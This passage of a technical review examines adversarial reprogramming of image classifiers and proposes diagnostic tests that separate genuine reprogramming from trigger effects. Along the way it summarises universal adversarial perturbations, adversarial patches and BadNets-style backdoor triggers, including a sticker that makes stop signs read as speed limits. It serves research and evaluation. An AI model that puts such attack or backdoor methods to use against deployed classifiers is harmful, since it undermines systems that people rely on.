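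Changing the rank of the same program is a cleaner test of how its size matters. With a trained output layer, accuracy stopped improving at rank 4. With iterative remapping, whose mapping has no trained numbers, it kept improving until about rank 16. Jin and colleagues suggest that the program has to be more expressive when the mapping can't adapt. All the comparisons use a fixed number of training images, so they don't show whether a smaller program needs fewer examples. Ye and colleagues cite the low-rank design as a way to need fewer examples, but even with 5,376 numbers, their linear formula would give a bound of about 15 for 60,000 examples.

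In Zheng and colleagues' experiments, the largest frames had the highest test accuracy, so the benefit of a better program evidently outweighed any extra overfitting.

### Programs that vary with the input

Cai, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-specific Masks for Visual Reprogramming-based Prompting*, instead make the input transformation more flexible. They noticed that using one shared pattern and mask raised the loss on some training images, even as it lowered the average. In their example of three cat photographs, the network's confidence was highest with a mask covering the whole picture for an Abyssinian, a medium mask for a Sphynx and a narrow one for a Bengal.

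They keep a shared pattern δ but use a small convolutional network to produce a different mask for every image:

g(x) = r(x) + δ ⊙ f_mask(r(x))

where r(x) is the enlarged target image. The mask has its own values for each of the three colour channels. Gradient descent learns δ and the weights of the small network together.

Cai and colleagues justify this with a theorem. If one set of classifiers contains another, the best classifier in the larger set is at least as good, so the approximation error can't be greater. A mask generator that can give every image the same mask includes the ordinary program as a special case. The theorem doesn't cover the estimation error, which may rise because there is more to learn. Cai and colleagues tested the method on eleven datasets and report better accuracy with both a ResNet and a vision transformer.

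Controls are also more important when the mask depends on the image. The small network that produces the mask could learn to recognise some of the target classes and encode them in the strength of the pattern, so that the source model would only have to detect how strong the pattern is. The user could test this by training the same small network directly on the target task with a linear layer on top, or by learning the masks for a source model with random weights. If either came close to the original accuracy, the source model's learned features would account for little of it.

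### The controls that researchers have run

Networks with random weights are by far the most common control. Elsayed and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, Englert and Lazić, and Ye and colleagues used them, as did Neekhara and colleagues in both their studies. However, the 2018 image experiments tested random networks only on MNIST digits, and not on CIFAR-10, where the programs overfitted slightly.

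Simple classifiers are less common as baselines. Neekhara and colleagues trained a one-layer network on their text tasks, and later replaced the image network with a linear layer for text and DNA. For CIFAR-10, Elsayed and colleagues only compared their accuracy with published results for fully connected networks. Ye and colleagues compared theirs with the accuracy of always guessing the more common answer, which is an even weaker standard.

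None of Elsayed and colleagues, Zheng and colleagues, or Ye and colleagues report a test with shuffled labels or a control task. A test with shuffled labels would need only one more run of a search that the researchers have already set up. It would be most informative where the training set is small compared with the program, as in Zheng and colleagues' failed attempts to reprogram the networks trained on Chinese digits.

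## Telling reprogramming from a trigger effect

A held-out test can expose memorisation, but not a trigger effect, which usually forces the same answer on new inputs as on training inputs. To detect a trigger effect, the user has to check whether the network's answers change with the target input.

### Patterns that force an answer

Patterns that force an answer are older than reprogramming. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2016) showed that one faint pattern can make a classifier mislabel most photographs. The paper calls a pattern universal if it stays within a size limit and changes the predicted label of at least a chosen share of images.

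Their algorithm goes through a set of training images. Whenever the current pattern fails to change an image's label, the algorithm adds the smallest further change that succeeds, then brings the pattern back within the limit. With 10,000 training images and a limit of 10 on the 0 to 255 pixel scale, the patterns changed the labels of 78 to 94 per cent of 50,000 new photographs, depending on the network.

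This attack is *untargeted*, which means that any new label counts as a success. Even so, most images moved to a few *dominant labels* that nobody had chosen in advance. In a *targeted* attack, which Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, studied, the attacker picks a label t and looks for the pattern δ that minimises the average of

ℓ(x + δ, t)

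over the images x. Someone who learns a program minimises the average of

ℓ(x + δ, h(y))

instead. The only difference is that t is the same for every image, while h(y) depends on the image's class. If all the training inputs belonged to one class, the two searches would be identical, and the program would be a targeted universal perturbation. High gradient alignment before optimisation doesn't distinguish a program from such a perturbation.

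An *adversarial patch* is a printed pattern that someone can place anywhere in a scene. Brown and colleagues introduced it in *Adversarial Patch* (2017). When they put a sticker designed for the class "toaster" on a table, the classifier VGG16 labelled the photograph a toaster with 99 per cent confidence. Like a frame around a digit, a patch leaves the rest of the picture unchanged. But it works by making the classifier ignore the rest of the picture, which would make a program fail.

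A *backdoor trigger* requires control over the network's training. Gu and colleagues described this attack in *BadNets* (2017). As *Backdoor Attack Detection in Computer Vision by Applying Matrix Factorization* (2022) summarises it, the attacker adds a small pattern to some of the training images and changes their labels, and the network learns to give the attacker's label whenever the pattern appears. In one experiment, a classifier of American street signs classified stop signs as speed limits if they had a special sticker. It worked normally on other pictures, so the usual validation tests didn't reveal the backdoor. The attacker can choose almost any pattern because training adapts the weights to it, whereas an adversarial program has to work with weights that are already frozen.

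Elsayed and colleagues distinguish reprogramming by the attacker's goal, which is a specific functionality rather than a fixed output. But a search for a program can still end in a fixed output. A universal perturbation of size 10 uses about 4 per cent of the pixel range, while a program may use all of it and often covers more than 98 per cent of the picture. Such a program could easily overwhelm the target input, as probably happened in Englert and Lazić's faintest blends.

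### How much the image still matters

Zhang, Benz and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations*, tested whether an image or a perturbation has more influence on the output. They ran the network on the image alone, the perturbation alone and their sum, and recorded all 1,000 logits each time. They calculated the Pearson correlation between the logits for the sum and those for each part. A correlation of 1 means the two lists of logits rise and fall together exactly, and 0 means they have no linear relation. The part with the higher correlation has more influence.

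They first checked this measure on ordinary photographs. They added together 1,000 random pairs and classified the sums with VGG19. In 445 pairs, the sum got the same label as one of the two photographs, and in 96 per cent of these, that photograph had the higher correlation. In the other 555 pairs, the sum got a label that neither photograph had. The two correlations were closer together in this group, averaging 0.63 and 0.33, compared with 0.74 and 0.27 in the first group.

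Their main analysis combined one photograph with several kinds of pattern:

- With moderate random noise, the logits for the photograph and for the sum had a correlation of 0.91, so the photograph dominated.
- With a universal perturbation targeted at "sea lion", the photograph's correlation fell to nearly 0, and the perturbation's was higher.
- With an untargeted universal perturbation, the perturbation still dominated, but less strongly.
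- With a perturbation designed for this one photograph, the photograph dominated, even though the network misclassified the result.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations contain features of their own and that images behave like noise relative to the perturbations. They base this on one photograph and one network, which is limited evidence, although they report more cases in a supplement.

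A second experiment strengthens this conclusion. If images are only background noise to a targeted perturbation, it shouldn't matter much which images the attacker uses to learn it. For GoogLeNet, perturbations learned from ImageNet photographs forced the chosen label on 59.9 per cent of test images, and those learned from three other collections of photographs did so on 58.9 to 60.0 per cent. Plain white images and random noise gave worse results, however, so the background does matter somewhat.

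Park and colleagues found further evidence that these patterns have features of their own. They cut targeted perturbations into small squares and tested each one separately. People could best recognise the target class, such as a bird, in the squares that most often forced the target label.

*Data-free Universal Adversarial Perturbation and Black-box Attack* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2021), from the same group, is the closest thing to a replication. They learned an untargeted perturbation that changed VGG16's labels for 97.4 per cent of images. VGG16 classified 90.1 per cent of all the perturbed images as "brain coral". Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues had suggested that dominant labels occupy large regions of image space. But random noise changed 42.7 per cent of the labels, and VGG16 classified only 0.1 per cent of the noisy images as "brain coral", which counts against that explanation.

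In the 2021 study, the logits for the perturbation alone almost matched the average logits for the perturbed images. A comparison on 100 separate images is more informative, because averaging removes much of what differs between images. The network's response to a perturbed image was closer to its response to the clean image in the first few layers, but closer to its response to the perturbation alone in most later layers.

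In *FG-UAP*, a different group (Ye, Cheng and Huang, 2022) tested what label a perturbation gets as the only input, using nine networks, including three vision transformers. In every network, the label the perturbation got on its own was also the most common label among the perturbed images. They didn't repeat the logit correlations. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (2023) uses such correlations to compare perturbations with one another instead of with images.

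In the *FG-UAP* experiments, the share of images that received the most common label ranged from 93.5 per cent for VGG19 to 35.2 per cent for AlexNet, even though the AlexNet perturbation changed almost 98 per cent of the labels. A universal perturbation can therefore change nearly every label without forcing the same one each time, so it doesn't always produce a trigger effect.

The image still has some influence on the label even under a strong perturbation. In the 2021 study, five perturbations for VGG16 each left between 1,282 and 1,438 of 50,000 labels unchanged. Any two of them failed on more than 1,000 of the same images, whereas chance would give fewer than 40. Zhang and colleagues report that these images tend to contain repetitive patterns and many edges. A trigger effect in reprogramming is likely to have exceptions too, so a few differing answers don't rule it out.

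### When a constant answer scores 90 per cent

A constant answer is most deceptive when one class is much more common than the others. Suppose a user reprograms an image classifier to detect a disease and tests it on 1,000 scans, of which 900 are healthy. One program forces the answer "healthy" every time. A second program gets 80 per cent of each class right. These are the results in per cent:

| Measure | Always "healthy" | Right on 80 per cent of each class |
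|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90 | 80 |
| Recall, healthy scans | 100 | 80 |
| Recall, diseased scans | 0 | 80 |
| Balanced accuracy | 50 | 80 |

The *recall* of a class is the share of its inputs that the network classifies correctly, and *balanced accuracy* is the average recall over all classes. A network that gives every input the same answer has a recall of 100 per cent for one class and 0 for the others, so its balanced accuracy is 50 per cent with two classes and 10 per cent with ten, however common each class is.

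Balanced accuracy can hide differences between classes, so the user should also report the recall for each class. With two classes, a balanced accuracy of 80 per cent could mean that the network recognises every healthy scan but only 60 per cent of the diseased ones.

The usual training loss can lead a search to a constant answer. If 90 per cent of the scans are healthy, a network that gives both labels a probability of 50 per cent on every scan has a cross-entropy loss of 0.69. If it instead gives "healthy" a probability of 90 per cent on every scan, the loss falls to 0.33, although the network still can't tell any two scans apart. Giving the two classes equal total weight in the loss removes this gain.

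With ten equally common classes, the best a network can do without using the input is to give each label a probability of 10 per cent, which has a loss of 2.30. Giving one label 99 per cent every time would raise the loss to about 6.1, so a confident constant answer on balanced data suggests that the search has gone badly wrong. But the network will also label every digit a tench if the ten probabilities are almost equal and "tench" is always slightly ahead.

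### What 20 per cent on ten classes can mean

A *confusion matrix* has a row for each true class and a column for each predicted class, and each cell counts the inputs with that pair of classes. If a program works, most inputs lie on the diagonal, where the true and predicted classes match. A trigger effect puts them all in one column. If the network separates the classes but the output mapping is wrong, the inputs in each row are concentrated in one cell, and these cells lie in different columns but off the diagonal.

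The failures that Zheng and colleagues report show why the matrix matters. Three of their programs scored between 19 and 22 per cent on MNIST. A network could score about 20 per cent by recognising two digits perfectly and giving the other eight one of the same two labels, which would be close to a trigger effect. It could also get that score by classifying a fifth of the images of every digit correctly, in which case it would be responding weakly to all ten classes.

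The three accuracies alone don't show which of these happened. Zheng and colleagues published confusion matrices for four representative cases, before and after learning the program. They remarked that a different label mapping would help with at most three of the ten classes. If that remark is about the failed networks after reprogramming, those networks were lumping most digits together.

A network's accuracy sets a minimum for the number of labels it uses. If the ten classes were equal in size, a network using two labels could score at most 20 per cent, so the highest of these scores, 21.8 per cent, would require at least three. But MNIST classes differ slightly in size. The digits 1 and 2 make up 21.7 per cent of the test images, and a random sample of 1,000 could contain enough of them for two labels to reach 21.8 per cent.

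Before they had a program, random AlexNet and EfficientNet networks both scored exactly 11.8 per cent on MNIST and exactly 9.0 per cent on Chinese digits. Two such different networks are unlikely to tie on both datasets by chance. The simplest explanation is that each gave every image in a dataset the same label, so its accuracy was the share of that digit in the test sample.

Learning a program didn't change either of EfficientNet's scores, so its constant answer probably came from the network itself. A constant answer is evidence of a trigger effect only if it depends on the program, so it helps to also make a confusion matrix with the program removed.

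### Testing whether the answer follows the input

Confusion matrices are a published test for reprogrammed networks, but the other tests below are less established. Running a pattern on its own and correlating logits come from the studies of universal perturbations. Elsayed and colleagues and Zheng and colleagues don't report using either test on their programs, swapping target inputs, or measuring the information that predictions share with the true labels. Applying these four tests to a program is therefore a proposal, although they rely on standard methods.

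The table shows the expected results for three idealised cases with ten equally common digits. The program is always right, and the trigger always produces "0". The mixture behaves like the program on half of the images of each digit and like the trigger on the other half.

| Test | Program | Trigger | Mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, per cent | 100 | 10 | 55 |
| Confusion matrix | Diagonal | One column | Diagonal and one column |
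| Images with the same answer as a blank input, per cent | 10 | 100 | 55 |
| Answers that change when a random other image replaces the first, per cent | 90 | 0 | 68 |
| Information shared by prediction and true digit, bits | 3.32 | 0 | 1.52 |

#### A blank input

To test a program on a blank input, the user leaves the program in place and removes the digit. The network has to give some answer even if the program works perfectly, so the answer is weak evidence on its own. The more useful measure is how many real digits get the same answer. In the table, the blank input gets a "0" in both the mixture and the trigger case.

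The two-neuron network from the earlier section shows the difference. With the useful program (0, −1), the output is 0 for the blank input x = 0 and for x = −1, but 1 for x = 1. With the oversized program (5, 5), the output is 10 for all three inputs.

The user should try several blank inputs, such as a black square, a grey square and the average of all the digits, because the network may respond strongly to a plain square. If all the blank inputs give the same answer as most real digits, a trigger effect is likely.

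#### Swapped and scrambled inputs

In a swap test, the user replaces each target input with one chosen at random and keeps the original label for comparison. With ten equally common classes, accuracy after the swap should be 10 per cent for both a program and a trigger, so the user tells them apart by how far accuracy falls. In the disease example, the trigger's accuracy stays at 90 per cent, while the useful program's falls from 80 to 69 per cent.

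With a fixed program, the swap gives no information beyond a confusion matrix, because the network's output for an image doesn't depend on which image it replaced. The swap is more useful when the pattern depends on the input, as in Cai and colleagues' method, which uses a separate mask for each image. The user could compute the mask from a picture of a cat and apply it to a picture of a dog. If the output is still "cat", the mask determines the output, and the small network that produces the masks is doing the classification. If the output changes to "dog", the source model is using the picture itself.

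The user can also shuffle the pixels of each target input, using a new random order for each one. A program that relies on the shapes of digits should then do little better than chance, while a trigger's answers should stay the same. Elsayed and colleagues also tested shuffled digits, but they trained their program on the shuffled images.

Answers that stay the same after scrambling don't always indicate a trigger effect. In the counting task, a program could count the squares correctly using only total brightness, which scrambling doesn't change.

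#### Shared information

*Mutual information* measures how much one learns about the true class from the predicted one. If p(y, k) is the share of inputs with true class y and prediction k, it is

I = Σ p(y, k) log₂ [p(y, k) / (p(y) p(k))]

where p(y) and p(k) are the overall shares of the true class and the prediction. A constant prediction gives 0 bits, because it is the same for every class. The maximum for ten equally common classes is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits.

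Mutual information can distinguish the two ways of scoring 20 per cent. It is 0.47 bits if the network separates one digit perfectly and gives all the others the same second label, but only 0.06 bits if the network is right on a fifth of each class and its mistakes are spread evenly.

Unlike accuracy, mutual information doesn't depend on the output mapping. A network that always mistakes 3 for 8 and 8 for 3 still has the maximum mutual information of 3.32 bits, although its accuracy is 80 per cent. If mutual information is high but accuracy is low, the problem is therefore probably in the mapping. If mutual information is low, the problem is probably in the program or the source model.

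Estimates of mutual information from small samples are too high, because chance produces some apparent agreement. With 1,000 images and ten labels in regular use, unrelated predictions would give about 0.06 bits on average. The user can correct for this by shuffling the predictions among the images many times, calculating the mutual information each time, and subtracting the average from the original estimate.

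#### Logit correlation

The correlation test of Zhang and colleagues needs an adjustment for reprogramming. A trigger should produce a high correlation between the logits for the program alone and those for the program and digit together, but a good program may produce one too, because it may raise the logits of the ten ImageNet labels that stand for digits and suppress the other 990 on every input.

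For example, suppose the program alone gives "tench" a logit of 1, the other nine digit labels 0, and the remaining 990 labels −10. Adding an image of the digit 3 raises the logit of "tiger shark" from 0 to 5, so the network classifies the digit correctly. The correlation between the logits with and without the digit is 0.99 over all 1,000 labels, which would suggest that the digit hardly matters, but it is 0.09 over the ten digit labels alone.

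The correlation over all labels can also be misleadingly low. If "tench" always has a logit of 20 while the other 999 logits vary randomly with a standard deviation of 2, the network always predicts "tench", but the correlation is only about 0.09.

The user should therefore calculate the correlation over the labels that the output mapping uses, separately for each target input. A strong trigger should give values near 1 for almost all inputs, and a working program should give low values for most of them. A mixture should give both, with the high values on the inputs that the program overrides. Averaging the logits over all inputs first would hide this pattern.
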